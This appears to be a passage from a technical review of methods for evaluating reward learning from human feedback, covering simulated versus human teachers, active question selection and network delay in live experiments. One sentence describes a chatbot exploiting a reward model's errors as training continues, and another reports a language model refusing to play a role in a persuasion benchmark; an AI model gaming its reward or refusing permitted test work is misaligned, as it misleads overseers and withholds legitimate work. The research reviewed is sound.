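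When people gave the feedback, the new step still significantly improved either the final score or the speed of learning in each of the two tasks, and in the cart task it worked about as well with people as with the program. But the experiment with people covered only one of the 36 simulated combinations, plus a task that was not among the nine. Muslimani and Taylor call the design "between-subjects", although each participant taught with both methods, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results for whichever method came second.

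The other test is in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (January 2026). Its method, R4, learns from ratings. The older method RbRL sorts predicted rewards into bins with fixed boundaries. R4 instead takes one clip from each rating class and adjusts the reward model until it puts the clips in the same order as the person did, so it doesn't matter how far apart a person's "good" and "very good" are.

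With simulated ratings of recorded clips, R4 learned faster or reached higher final scores than RbRL in all three tasks. Eight people then gave 100 ratings each in one or both of two tasks. They chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a class, and many gave different ratings to clips with almost the same true reward. With these ratings, R4 still learned faster and reached higher scores than RbRL in both tasks.

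In further experiments, simulated teachers gave ratings while the agent was learning, and R4 reached higher final scores than all four methods it was compared with in four of six tasks. The human study used fixed clips, so it did not test ratings given during learning.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the same laboratory, and in both cases the inventors of a new method compared it with an older one. A method that lost its advantage with people would have been harder to publish. Both samples are small. Most methods have no such test. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences, published between 2012 and 2024, and found that fewer than half had tested their method on anyone but the researchers.

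### Language models in place of people

A language model can hold a conversation as a simulated user, which a simulated teacher that adds up rewards can't do. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight tasks in which an agent has to get information from a simulated user or persuade it. In one, the agent guesses what the user is thinking of. Fixed rules determine the points, but the agent needs the user's answers to earn them. Qian and colleagues trained the agents with the open model Qwen3-32B as the user and tested them with GPT-4o.

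Five PhD students then replaced GPT-4o in two of the tasks. In the guessing game, the success rate rose from 61% to 78% for a four-billion-parameter agent and from 56% to 78% for an eight-billion-parameter agent. GPT-4o had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while the students treated the task as a cooperative game and gave hints, for example that an event had happened in the past, "but not that far". The tests with GPT-4o therefore underestimated how well both agents would do with these people. The smaller agent had solved two more of the 41 puzzles than the larger one with GPT-4o, but the two tied with the students.

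Other people may be less helpful than five PhD students playing a game. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for language agents, points out that real users are often vague. The same simulated user can therefore be less helpful than one group of people and more helpful than another.

Results also depend on which language model simulates the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested an agent trained with *UserRL*, and an improved version of that agent, with five language models as the user. In the persuasion task, the original agent scored 45 with GPT-5.6 and 9 with Kimi K3. It scored zero with Claude Opus 5 because that model refused to play the person being persuaded, so that score doesn't measure the agent's ability. The improved agent had the higher average over all eight tasks with each of the five models, but in the guessing game alone, the original agent scored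 higher with two of them.

This consistency is less reassuring because the five models learned from similar text and may share habits that people don't have. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, for example, a researcher who had used only the weaker language models as judges would have concluded that debate barely helps.

### Can researchers correct the simulated teacher?

Supporters of simulation can reasonably argue that once researchers have measured how simulated teachers' answers differ from people's, they can build those differences into the next simulation. The error-prone teachers in *B-Pref* were a step in this direction, although their error rates were assumed rather than measured.

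Dubois and colleagues compared simulated teachers with people. Their first simulated teacher, GPT-4 with a single prompt, agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other, but its answers were too consistent. When a chatbot trains for too long on a reward model, it starts to exploit the model's errors, and its replies get worse while their predicted reward continues to rise. Experiments with the consistent teacher did not reproduce this decline properly. Dubois and colleagues then added variation and random reversals to the teacher's answers. This made individual answers less accurate, but the simulation now showed the same decline as training with human answers.

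Another correction is to change the rule that simulated teachers use to compare clips. Suppose neither of two clips from Frozen Lake reaches the goal, but in one the agent walks towards it and in the other towards a hole. A program that adds up rewards gets zero for both and rates them equal, which few people would do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes a rule based on regret, meaning how much worse the agent's choices were than the best ones available. When simulated teachers followed this rule, the learner found a near-optimal policy more often than with summed rewards, regardless of how many answers it received. The experiment shows that answers based on regret would be more informative, but finding out whether people answer this way requires human data.

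*UserLM-R1* (2026) trains a language model to play users in conversations, each with their own goals and a consistent character. Agents trained with it did better in sales and hiring conversations than agents trained with the general model DeepSeek-R1, particularly with assertive or demanding users. This doesn't show that experiments with the simulated users would rank competing methods in the same order as experiments with people.

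The results of Metcalf and colleagues are harder to reproduce with a simulated teacher, because the crowd was better than the program at the start of training and worse at the end. No fixed error rate would produce this change. A program that declares ties between poor clips and makes mistakes on close pairs might match the crowd more closely, and *B-Pref* already has settings for both behaviors. Metcalf and colleagues compared the crowd only with a perfect simulated teacher, so the difference they found is probably larger than the difference between people and a carefully designed program.

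Researchers can correct only the differences they know about between simulated teachers and people, and someone had to look at the clips to notice that a robot closer to the goal was lying on its back. Such checks can be quick. For most of their datasets, Kim and colleagues needed no more than ten minutes of human time to collect 100 to 500 answers. Researchers could collect human answers for each new task before relying on a simulated teacher.

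## Can methods for choosing questions be compared on people?

A few hundred human answers are enough to compare two reward models, because both models can train on the same answers. Active querying is harder to test because each method selects different questions, and its next question depends on the answers so far. Researchers have compared such methods on people, but mostly in robot tasks where the software can update its estimates within seconds. None of the three robot studies described below included a condition with randomly chosen questions, so they can't show how much people gain from active querying.

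### From a belief to the next question

Active querying starts from a belief, which gives a probability to every reward function the person might have in mind. Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person may care only about keeping the cup away from a laptop, only about keeping it away from people, only about keeping it low, or only about a short route. The learner gives each of these four rewards a probability of 0.25.

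The robot shows two routes. Route A is short and low but passes close to the laptop and a person. Route B is long and high but avoids both. Someone who cares about length or height should choose A, and the others should choose B. People make mistakes, so we assume they give the answer that fits their reward 90% of the time.

If the person picks A, the learner multiplies the probability of each reward by the chance that someone with that reward would pick A. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The two rewards that favour A rise from 0.25 to 0.45 each, and the other two fall to 0.05 each. This is Bayes' rule, and the learner applies it again after every answer.

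Real tasks have more than four possible rewards. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance to obstacles, and represent the learner's belief by random samples of the weights. The learner scores many possible questions (500,000 in their simulations), asks the best one, updates the belief and repeats. Planning a whole series of questions in advance would be better, but it would take far too much computation.

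### Two scores for a question

Volume removal, an older score, is the amount of probability that an answer is expected to eliminate. In the example, answer A leaves 0.225 for each of the two rewards that favour A and 0.025 for each of the other two, before rescaling. These add up to 0.5, so answer A removes 0.5, as would answer B.

Mutual information, also called information gain, is the entropy of the predicted answer minus its expected entropy once the reward is known:

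gain = H(answer) − average over rewards of H(answer, given the reward)

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for an answer that is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even if the learner knew the reward, because people don't always answer consistently.

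In the example, the learner assigns A and B equal probability, so the first term is 1 bit. The second is H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The update above gives the same result, because the entropy of the belief falls from 2 bits, when the four rewards are equally likely, to 1.47 bits after the answer.

Now suppose the two routes differ by only a few centimetres. The same two rewards favour A, but people can hardly see the difference and give the fitting answer only 60% of the time. The second term rises to 0.97, so the gain falls to 0.03 bits.

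In a third question, one reward favors route B and the other three favor route A. Compared with A, B stays further from the laptop but is longer, higher and closer to a person. At 90% reliability, the learner expects the answer B with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The first term is then 0.88 bits, and the gain is 0.41 bits.

| Question | Predicted answers | Information gain | Volume removal |
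|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewards against two, 90% reliable | 50% / 50% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Two rewards against two, 60% reliable | 50% / 50% | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| One reward against three, 90% reliable | 30% / 70% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Two identical routes | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

Volume removal gives the same score to the easy question and the nearly unanswerable one. It ranks the nearly unanswerable question above the one that sets one reward against three, even though the latter yields 14 times as much information. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options always gets the highest possible score. They think volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a different one.

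Information gain avoids this fault, but it depends on how reliable the software assumes people's answers are. If people answer the first question correctly 70% of the time and the software assumes 90%, it calculates a gain of 0.53 bits when the true gain is 0.12. The software would also change its belief too much after each answer.

The learner can also use the score to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the gain of each question and prove that the learner should stop once the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the learner would ask the first and third questions in the table but not the second. The researcher still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a question must yield to justify taking a person's time.

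### What APReL provides

APReL lets researchers try different ways of choosing questions without programming each one from scratch. Bıyık and colleagues divided this Python library into modules that a researcher can replace separately:

- The environment module takes a Gym task and a function that turns each trajectory into a list of features.
- The query module offers a choice between trajectories, a choice with an "about equal" option, and a full ranking.
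- The user model gives the probability of each answer for a given reward.
- The belief module updates the probabilities of the possible rewards.
- The query optimiser scores the possible questions and picks one question or a batch.
- The assessment module compares the learned reward with information from the person.

The optimiser includes five acquisition functions for scoring questions. Besides volume removal and mutual information, it has disagreement, which picks two likely rewards that differ greatly and shows the best trajectory for each. Regret and Thompson sampling are meant for researchers who mainly want the best trajectory and don't need the full reward function.

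When questions are chosen in batches, the 20 highest-scoring ones are often nearly identical, so answering one makes most of the others redundant. One of APReL's remedies, successive elimination, starts with a larger set of high-scoring questions. It finds the two most similar, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until the batch is the right size.

In APReL, either a person or a program that follows a user model can answer the questions, so a researcher can test a method in simulation and then use the same code with people. But APReL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the researcher already knows, which rules out the neural-network reward models used in most deep RL. It also picks its questions from a fixed set of trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues don't describe a web page for participants, a consent form or a recruitment system, so a laboratory would have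 to add these.

### What happened when people answered

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain in a study of 27 people. Fifteen judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 judged a Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. Participants first ranked the features by importance to help keep their answers consistent. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each one.

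People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several questions with options that people could not tell apart, and this difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. In these two tasks, participants also watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and on average they preferred the one from information gain. This preference is better evidence than the ease ratings, because questions could be easy to answer and still provide little information.

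Participants in this study had their own preferences, so there was no correct reward to compare with the learned one. *CRED* solved this by assigning participants a preference, such as favouring routes on which a robot arm didn't pass over electronics. The experimenters could then calculate the correlation between the learned reward and the assigned one.

*CRED* draws several different rewards from the belief, plans the best route for each, and shows the pair of routes with the highest information gain. It can also change the scene, for example by turning a road from grass to gravel, to make the routes differ in a useful way. After six answers, the median correlation was 0.97 for the robot arm and 0.78 for a delivery robot. A competing method that also used information gain, but chose from random movements in random scenes, reached 0.75 and 0.57. The difference was significant only for the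 delivery robot.

In simulation, the competing method had performed about as well as CRED on the delivery task. Its routes did not have to reach the destination, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret. This does not affect a simulated teacher that adds up features, so simulation alone would not have shown the difference between the two methods on this task.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, found another case where results in simulation differed from results with people. Their robot has already learned from demonstrations that neglected one feature, such as the distance to the laptop. The standard approach starts with the belief those demonstrations produced, including the errors about the neglected feature. Their method keeps the belief about the well-taught features but starts with no assumption about the neglected one. They also tell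 the person which feature the robot is uncertain about.

Twelve people tried all four combinations of old or new starting belief, with or without the explanation. Each combination had two tasks of ten questions, so every participant answered 80 questions, and the software updated the belief after each answer. The new starting belief and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than separately. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation, though their final rankings of the four combinations showed no significant preference. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves.

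In the simulations, adding explanations to the standard method lowered its final score. The simulated person considers all the features effortlessly, so an instruction to focus on one of them only makes the answers less informative. Real people can't attend to everything at once, so the explanation helps them. But the human result is somewhat idealised, because the experimenters told the software which feature had been neglected. In normal use, the software would have to infer this from the demonstrations and would sometimes be wrong.

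### Chosen questions against random ones

The evidence on random questions comes mainly from simulated teachers. *B-Pref* compared several ways of choosing questions for PEBBLE, the better of its two algorithms, on a four-legged robot called Quadruped. At each feedback session, the software drew a large number of random pairs and then selected some of them by one of these criteria:

- *Disagreement* selects pairs on which three separately trained reward models give the most different predictions.
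- *Entropy* selects pairs for which one model's prediction is closest to 50/50.
- *Coverage* selects pairs that differ as much as possible from each other.

Disagreement and entropy led to better agents than random selection. *B-Pref* reports that coverage gave no improvement and slowed the selection down.

Random questions compare better with other methods in easier tasks. *PEBBLE* (2021), which introduced the algorithm of that name, found that choosing questions by disagreement or entropy helped with Quadruped, but not with two simpler walking robots. These methods made little difference when a robot arm closed a drawer or opened a window, but generally helped in the other robot-arm tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that disagreement improved performance in some tasks, most clearly in opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

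The case for random selection may be stronger with language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested whether an active method consistently outperforms random selection with the same number of comparisons, and found that random selection was hard to beat. A well-trained model already produces varied and sensible replies, so a random pair may be informative enough. A robot that has just begun to learn mostly flails, so many random pairs of its clips will give the reward model little information.

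Experiments with simulated teachers may also favour the wrong method. Entropy sampling looks for pairs that the model predicts at 50/50, including pairs whose two options are almost equally good. The Oracle in *B-Pref* still answers such questions correctly, but a person might have to guess. Disagreement sampling has less of this problem because it is unlikely to choose a pair when all three models predict 50/50 and therefore agree.

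Close pairs can still be useful if the teacher may declare a tie. With the Equal teacher in *B-Pref*, the uncertain questions led to more ties than random ones but still produced better agents. A method that does poorly when people must pick a winner could therefore do well when they can answer "no difference".

### When the agent has to pay for an answer

Mutual information measures how much an answer reveals about the reward, but some information about the reward makes no difference to what the agent should do. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that sees its reward only if it pays a fixed cost c. It tries to maximise

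the sum over all steps t of (R_t − c·q_t)

where R_t is the reward at step t, and q_t is 1 if the agent pays to observe it and 0 if it doesn't. The agent earns the reward in either case. A medical treatment works in a similar way, because the patient benefits whether or not the doctor orders an expensive test to measure the effect.

Under this objective, knowledge has no value unless the agent can use it. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a player gains nothing by using a question to learn how good that position is. A learner designed only to reduce its uncertainty about the reward might ask about it anyway.

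It is hard to calculate what an observation is worth. Suppose action A is known to succeed 60% of the time, and action B has succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. One more success would bring B to 6 of 11, or 55%, so the agent would still choose A. An agent that looked only one observation ahead would conclude that observing B is worthless, although it might learn from 20 more observations that B succeeds 80% of the time. An exact calculation is possible for simple choices like this one, but the number of cases grows as n^(2K) for n rounds and K actions. With 100 rounds and three actions, there are about a trillion cases.

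Krueger and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb. The agent estimates how many observations it would need to change its choice and multiplies this number by c, the cost per observation. It pays to observe if the result is less than the loss it expects from keeping its current choice. Suppose it needs 20 observations and expects to lose 100 points. It would pay if each observation cost 2, for a total of 40, but not if each cost 50, for a total of 1,000. In simulated tests with costs of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best competing method, but its performance depended less on the cost.

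The formulation assumes that the reward arrives immediately and that the agent can only ask about what it is doing now. The first assumption fails because a person takes several seconds to answer, and the second fails in experiments where people judge recorded clips. The penalty for asking a question is also hard to set, because nobody knows how many points in a game are worth ten seconds of a participant's attention. It may be easier to fix the participant's total time and let the agent decide how to use it.

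### Asking about invented behaviour

Most of these methods can only collect feedback on things an agent has already done, so a robot has to drive into a ditch before anyone can criticise it for doing so. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, which avoids this by generating hypothetical behaviour for people to evaluate.

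ReQueST first learns from recordings how the world responds to actions. These may be random movements or safe demonstrations. It then uses this model to generate imaginary trajectories, and the person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. An agent starts to act only when the person is satisfied with the reward model. ReQueST generates four kinds of trajectory:

- Some maximise the disagreement among several reward models, so that the answers are likely to change their predictions.
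- Some maximise the predicted reward, so that the person can correct behaviour that the model wrongly considers good.
- Some minimise the predicted reward, to provide examples of unsafe states.
- Some differ as much as possible from everything the person has labelled before.

A search for informative trajectories may produce pictures that make no sense, so ReQueST adds a term for realism and maximises J(τ) + λ·log p(τ). J(τ) scores how useful trajectory τ is as a question, and p(τ) is its probability according to the model of the world. The person may see incomprehensible behaviour if λ is zero, and sees only ordinary behaviour if λ is very large. The best value of λ differed from task to task.

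In a simple navigation task, agents trained in the lower left corner of a map but started the test in the upper right, near a trap. Methods that asked only about real behaviour never learned about the trap, because their agents had found the goal and stopped exploring, and these agents failed in 75% of the tests. ReQueST had asked about imaginary visits to the trap, and its agent avoided it every time. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows that, in a racing game, the car drives straight onto the grass in the trajectory with the lowest predicted reward and stands still in the most novel one.

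These results came from simulated users, who can label any state correctly. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied ReQueST in a three-dimensional environment, where training involved about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as RL normally does. People still have to recognise danger in a generated picture, so an experiment should check how well they understand the clips at different values of λ. ReQueST would also be difficult to test with a fixed set of recorded answers, because it generates its questions as it runs.

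### Who should start the exchange

A participant may notice a problem that the software would never ask about. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared feedback that participants start with feedback that the software requests. In a virtual workshop, participants sorted objects by colour while a robot brought them crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt. Two other robots sometimes crossed its path. Participants judged with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down whether the robot had kept enough distance. Twenty-three people could do this whenever they wished, and 21 received a prompt after every third crate the robot took to the belt.

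People gave more answers when prompted, 9.2 each on average compared with 5.2 when they volunteered them, with no clear difference in reported mental effort. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the volunteered answers matched these reports significantly better than the prompted ones did.

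This could be because the prompt came just after the robot had completed a delivery, when an earlier near miss may have seemed unimportant. The wording may also have mattered, since the robot always stopped within a metre of anyone in its way and so had technically kept enough distance even when it made people uncomfortable. A prompt straight after a close encounter might have worked much better, so the result is stronger evidence against this schedule than against prompts in general.

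Excluding the four people who gave no feedback also affects the comparison, because people seem more likely to stay silent when they aren't prompted. If all four were in the group that could choose when to give feedback, about 15% of that group gave none. The robot did not learn during the experiment, because the game engine's ordinary navigation software controlled it. The experiment therefore can't show whether five well-timed answers would train a better robot than nine prompted ones. To find out, researchers could train one reward model on each set of answers and test both on the same new encounters.

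### Why recorded answers rarely help

The easiest way to compare two methods for choosing questions would be to let each pick from a dataset that people have already answered, but such a dataset can lack most of the questions a method might pick. A set of 1,000 segments contains 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). If people have judged 2,000 of them, the number that Yuan and colleagues collected for most of their tasks, the dataset covers 0.4%. If a method picks 100 questions from all the pairs, the expected number with an answer is less than one.

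A researcher could let the methods choose only from the 2,000 answered pairs. This is a fair test of which method makes the best use of that dataset, but it may hide the advantage of a method whose best questions are missing from it. The researcher could instead use fewer segments. With about 2,000 answers, people can judge every pair among 63 segments, so the methods can choose any pair. But 63 segments may not include much variety, especially if the agent's behaviour is supposed to improve during the experiment.

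Ratings cover a collection much faster, because 1,000 segments need only 1,000 ratings. The researcher could then infer the answer for any pair from its two ratings. These answers would reproduce people's general preferences but not their difficulty with particular pairs, which is what matters when comparing volume removal with information gain. Comparing the methods therefore usually requires live participants.

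### Why live tests keep people waiting

In a live test, the software has to learn from each answer before it can choose the next question. Merker and colleagues could update their reward after every answer because it had only a few weights and they had generated the robot's movements in advance. A neural network takes longer to train. If retraining takes 30 seconds and each answer takes four, a person who answers 100 questions spends about seven minutes answering and 50 minutes waiting.

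If the software presents questions in batches of 20, it retrains only five times, and the waiting falls to 2.5 minutes. However, it chooses the 20th question in a batch without using the previous 19 answers. Simulated experiments often use much larger batches. In *B-Pref*, the largest budget for Quadruped was 2,000 questions in batches of 200. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would spend 10 to 17 minutes on each batch before the software learned from it.

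*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also calls it impractical to ask a person at every round. Its algorithm first collects many pairs of trajectories without asking anyone, then selects the most informative comparisons as a batch, so that several people could answer them in parallel. The software could also retrain in the background while the participant continues, which would avoid waiting but leave the software always a little out of date. At four seconds per answer, the participant would answer seven or eight questions during each 30-second update.

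Waiting time can also affect which method appears better. In a 20-minute session, a participant could answer 300 random questions at four seconds each, since the software can postpone all the training until the end. With a 30-second wait after each answer, the participant could answer only 35 chosen questions, so each would have to be worth more than eight random ones. If the questions came in batches of 20, with one wait per batch, the participant could answer about 218, and each would need to be worth only 1.4 random ones. Comparing methods at equal numbers of answers ignores waiting time, so an experiment should also report results for equal time.

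*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* fixed the time people spent giving feedback. Ten people with at least a year's experience of RL used each of two interfaces for seven rounds of three minutes. In the new interface, they could choose which clips to compare, but were told to follow the software's suggestions two-thirds of the time. A simulated hopping robot learned to move forward, and scored higher with feedback from the new interface than with feedback on ordinary pairs. The study changed both the interface and the way of choosing questions, so it can't separate their effects. A third condition, with the new interface and random suggestions, would show how much the choice of questions contributed.

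## Does network delay distort a live experiment?

If someone clicks "good" or "bad" while an agent keeps moving, a delay of a fraction of a second can attach the answer to the wrong move. Part of this delay is the person's reaction time, which affects every live experiment. Experiments over the internet add the round-trip time, which is how long a message takes to travel from the participant to the server and back. When participants instead compare two clips, waiting 30 seconds for a reward model to retrain loses them time, but their next answer still refers to the clips on the screen.

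### Which move was the click about?

TAMER, the algorithm that learns to predict a teacher's feedback, treats the reaction time as uncertain. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that each click refers to a single move, and calculate for every recent move the probability that it was the one. They start from a curve f(x), the probability density of a delay of x seconds between a move and the click about it. If a move began b seconds before the click and ended a seconds before it, then

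credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

The moves' credits add up to 1. The curve is zero below 0.2 seconds, because people can't react faster than that. TAMER averages the descriptions of the recent moves, weighted by their credit, and adjusts its prediction for this average towards the person's feedback.

In the game Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. For a click that arrives just as a move ends, the table compares the credit TAMER gives with the credit it should give if the network has added 200 milliseconds, making the true delay between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds.

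| When the move took place | Credit given | Correct credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 150 ms before the click arrived | 0% | 0% |
| 150 to 300 ms | 25% | 0% |
| 300 to 450 ms | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 450 to 600 ms | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 600 to 750 ms | 0% | 37.5% |
| 750 to 900 ms | 0% | 12.5% |

Half of the credit goes to the wrong moves, which always come after the right ones. At 30 frames a second, a 200-millisecond delay is six frames (0.2 × 30). If the agent makes a decision in every frame, the label is applied six decisions too late. A simulated car that brakes correctly and then turns into a wall could receive praise for the turn.

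A constant, known network delay would do no harm, because the experimenter could shift the whole curve by that amount. But delays differ between participants and from moment to moment. People's reaction times are also uncertain. In their experiments with GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues shifted all feedback by two seconds in bowling and by one second in the two maze games, because these values had worked best when they tried the system themselves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues introduced COACH in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds but set it to 0.198 seconds for their robot. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the best choice of curve as unclear and largely unexplored. An extra 200 milliseconds is therefore no larger than the existing uncertainty about the person, although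 it always makes feedback arrive later.

Some algorithms tolerate late clicks better than others. COACH credits the move made six steps before a click, at 33 milliseconds per step, and the moves before that one, with the credit normally falling by 5% for each step further back. If a click arrives 200 milliseconds later than assumed, about a quarter of its weight (1 − 0.95⁶) falls on moves that the agent made after the one the person was judging. However, COACH also spreads credit widely when the click is on time. Because algorithms differ in how well they tolerate delay, a slow connection could change which of two algorithms does better, even if the experimenter assigns participants at random.

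Network delay also matters less in slow tasks. In Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second, Knox and Stone didn't need to spread the credit for feedback over several steps. In the voice study by Knierim and colleagues, each step lasted 1.25 seconds, and their version of TAMER assigned credit using a curve that peaks at 0.28 seconds. A step gets 94% of the credit for a "no" that arrives as the step ends, and 80% if the "no" arrives 200 milliseconds later.

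Some evidence suggests that late feedback makes agents worse. Zhang and colleagues found that people with faster reflexes trained better agents in hide-and-seek, and they think this is because quick feedback is easier to match to the right move. This is only a correlation, and one of many that they tested. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied corrections, in which a supervisor takes over when the agent makes a mistake. Agents generally learned less from late corrections than from prompt ones. For example, if the supervisor takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

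These delays came from distraction, mistakes that were hard to see at first, and supervisors who trusted the agent to recover, so we can't tell from the results how much harm a delay of 200 milliseconds would do. Zhu and colleagues adjust for such delays by asking the supervisor how late each correction was, which they can do after the session. Network delay is easier to adjust for because software can measure it.

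### A server that calculates every frame

HIPPO Gym and SHARPIE run the task on a server, so every frame crosses the network. Suppose the server sends frame 100 to a participant with a round-trip time of 200 milliseconds. The frame takes 100 milliseconds to arrive, the participant clicks "good" 300 milliseconds later, and the click takes another 100 milliseconds to get back. Half a second has now passed, so if the game has kept running at 30 frames a second, it has reached frame 115. A learner that allows only for the 300 milliseconds of reaction time goes back nine frames and rewards frame 106 instead of frame 100.

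The server could instead wait for a reply before it calculates each new frame. This keeps the participant's screen in sync with the game, but limits the game to one frame per round trip, or five frames a second in this example.

The speed tests in *SHARPIE* show this kind of slowdown. The developers ran a trivial task that displays random noise, aimed for 30 frames a second, and added delays to the connection to simulate different distances.

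| Imitated location of participant | Added delay | Median round-trip time | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same computer | under 0.1 ms | 20 ms | 32 |
| Same local network | under 10 ms | 20 ms | 33 |
| Same country | under 20 ms | 27 ms | 27 |
| Same continent | 50 ms | 58 ms | 15 |
| Worldwide | 200 ms | 209 ms | 5 |

At the longest distance, the game advanced by almost exactly one frame per round trip, which suggests that the server was waiting for replies. If so, the delay mainly slows the game down. A ten-minute session has 18,000 frames at 30 frames a second, but only about 2,750 at the measured worldwide speed of 4.59 frames a second. If an experimenter recruits participants from several continents and gives each ten minutes, some agents will get much less practice than others, and their teachers may look less skilled as a result.

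The manuscript's summary describes interaction between distant participants as "seamless", with delays of no more than 0.21 seconds. The delay figure is accurate, but few people would call five frames a second seamless. The section on the tests more carefully recommends regional and worldwide use only for experiments that depend less on real-time interaction.

In another test, simulated participants all acted in one shared task, which ran at 33 frames a second with 10 participants, 30 with 50, 23 with 100 and 11 with 250. The text describes performance as nominal up to 100 participants and the frame rate as close to the target, but 23 frames a second is 29% below the rate for a single participant, and the slowest 5% of messages took at least 71 milliseconds, compared with 23 for one participant. Most teaching experiments have one person per agent, and a laboratory can spread these sessions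 over several servers, so this limit mainly affects group tasks.

Large pictures slowed the platform as much as distance did. With one participant on the same computer, it ran at 30 frames a second for pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, 12 for 512 by 512 and 3 for 1,024 by 1,024. Adding as many as 250 artificial agents made no difference to the speed, but these agents acted at random. Agents that choose each move with a neural network would need more computing time.

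### Sending every possible next picture

NiceWebRL also keeps the task on a server, but hides the delay by calculating the results of all possible actions before the participant chooses one. In Frozen Lake, one step would go like this:

1. The server calculates what would happen after "left", "down", "right" and "up", and sends the browser the current picture and the four possible next ones.
2. The browser shows the current picture and records the time, t₁.
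3. The participant presses "left". The browser records the time, t₂, and immediately shows the picture for "left".
4. The browser sends the action and both times to the server.
5. The server picks the matching state, calculates the next four results and sends their pictures.

On slippery ice, the server would also have to decide in advance which way the agent will slide after each action. The response time is t₂ − t₁, and the network can't affect it because the participant's own computer measures both times. The server saves the state of the game after every action, so a participant whose connection drops can continue from the same point.

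With this method, the server sends pictures only one step ahead. A participant who presses another key before the next four pictures arrive has to wait for them, so someone with a round-trip time of 200 milliseconds can make at most about five moves a second. To cover two steps, the server would need to send another 16 pictures, and to cover three, a further 64.

Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may require too much computation when there are many possible actions or when actions are continuous. For example, a robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million possible actions. They suggest training a model to predict which actions people are likely to choose and running the calculation only for those. NiceWebRL also requires tasks written with JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing, and supports at most two agents. If one of them is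 an artificial partner, the server calculates its move as part of the task, so the participant sees it respond without delay.

For teaching experiments, the times recorded in the browser are more useful than the pictures sent in advance. If the browser sends the number of the frame on the screen with each click, the learner can count back from that frame, and network delay no longer changes which frame the feedback is matched to. This would work on any platform, including those that run everything on a server. The learner would still have to estimate the person's reaction time, and the agent would still make a few more moves before the feedback reached it.

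### Running the task in the browser

Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG) can run the whole task on the participant's computer. The server sends the task's Python code, and the browser runs it with Pyodide, a version of Python for web browsers. A trained agent can run there too. According to MUG's documentation, the server then only delivers the parts of the experiment and collects the data. With one participant, nothing has to cross the network between a key press and the next picture.

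With two participants, each browser runs its own copy of the game, and the copies have to stay identical. If each browser waited for the other person's input, the delay would return. MUG instead uses rollback, a technique from online fighting games. Suppose Ana and Ben are cooking together in Overcooked:

1. At frame 100, Ana presses "up". Ben's input hasn't arrived yet, so Ana's browser assumes that he has repeated his last one, "left", and calculates frame 101.
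2. The browser makes the same assumption for the next two frames.
3. At frame 103, a message arrives with Ben's inputs. At frame 100 he had actually pressed the key to pick something up.
4. Ana's browser restores the state it saved at frame 100, replays the three frames with the correct inputs without showing them, and continues from the corrected frame 103.

Ana may see Ben's chef jump slightly, but her own chef never waits for Ben. The replay also has to fit into a frame of 33 milliseconds. In tests by McDonald and Gonzalez, the version of Overcooked that can run in a browser calculated about 450 steps a second. Three steps would therefore take about 7 milliseconds, though an old laptop might need longer.

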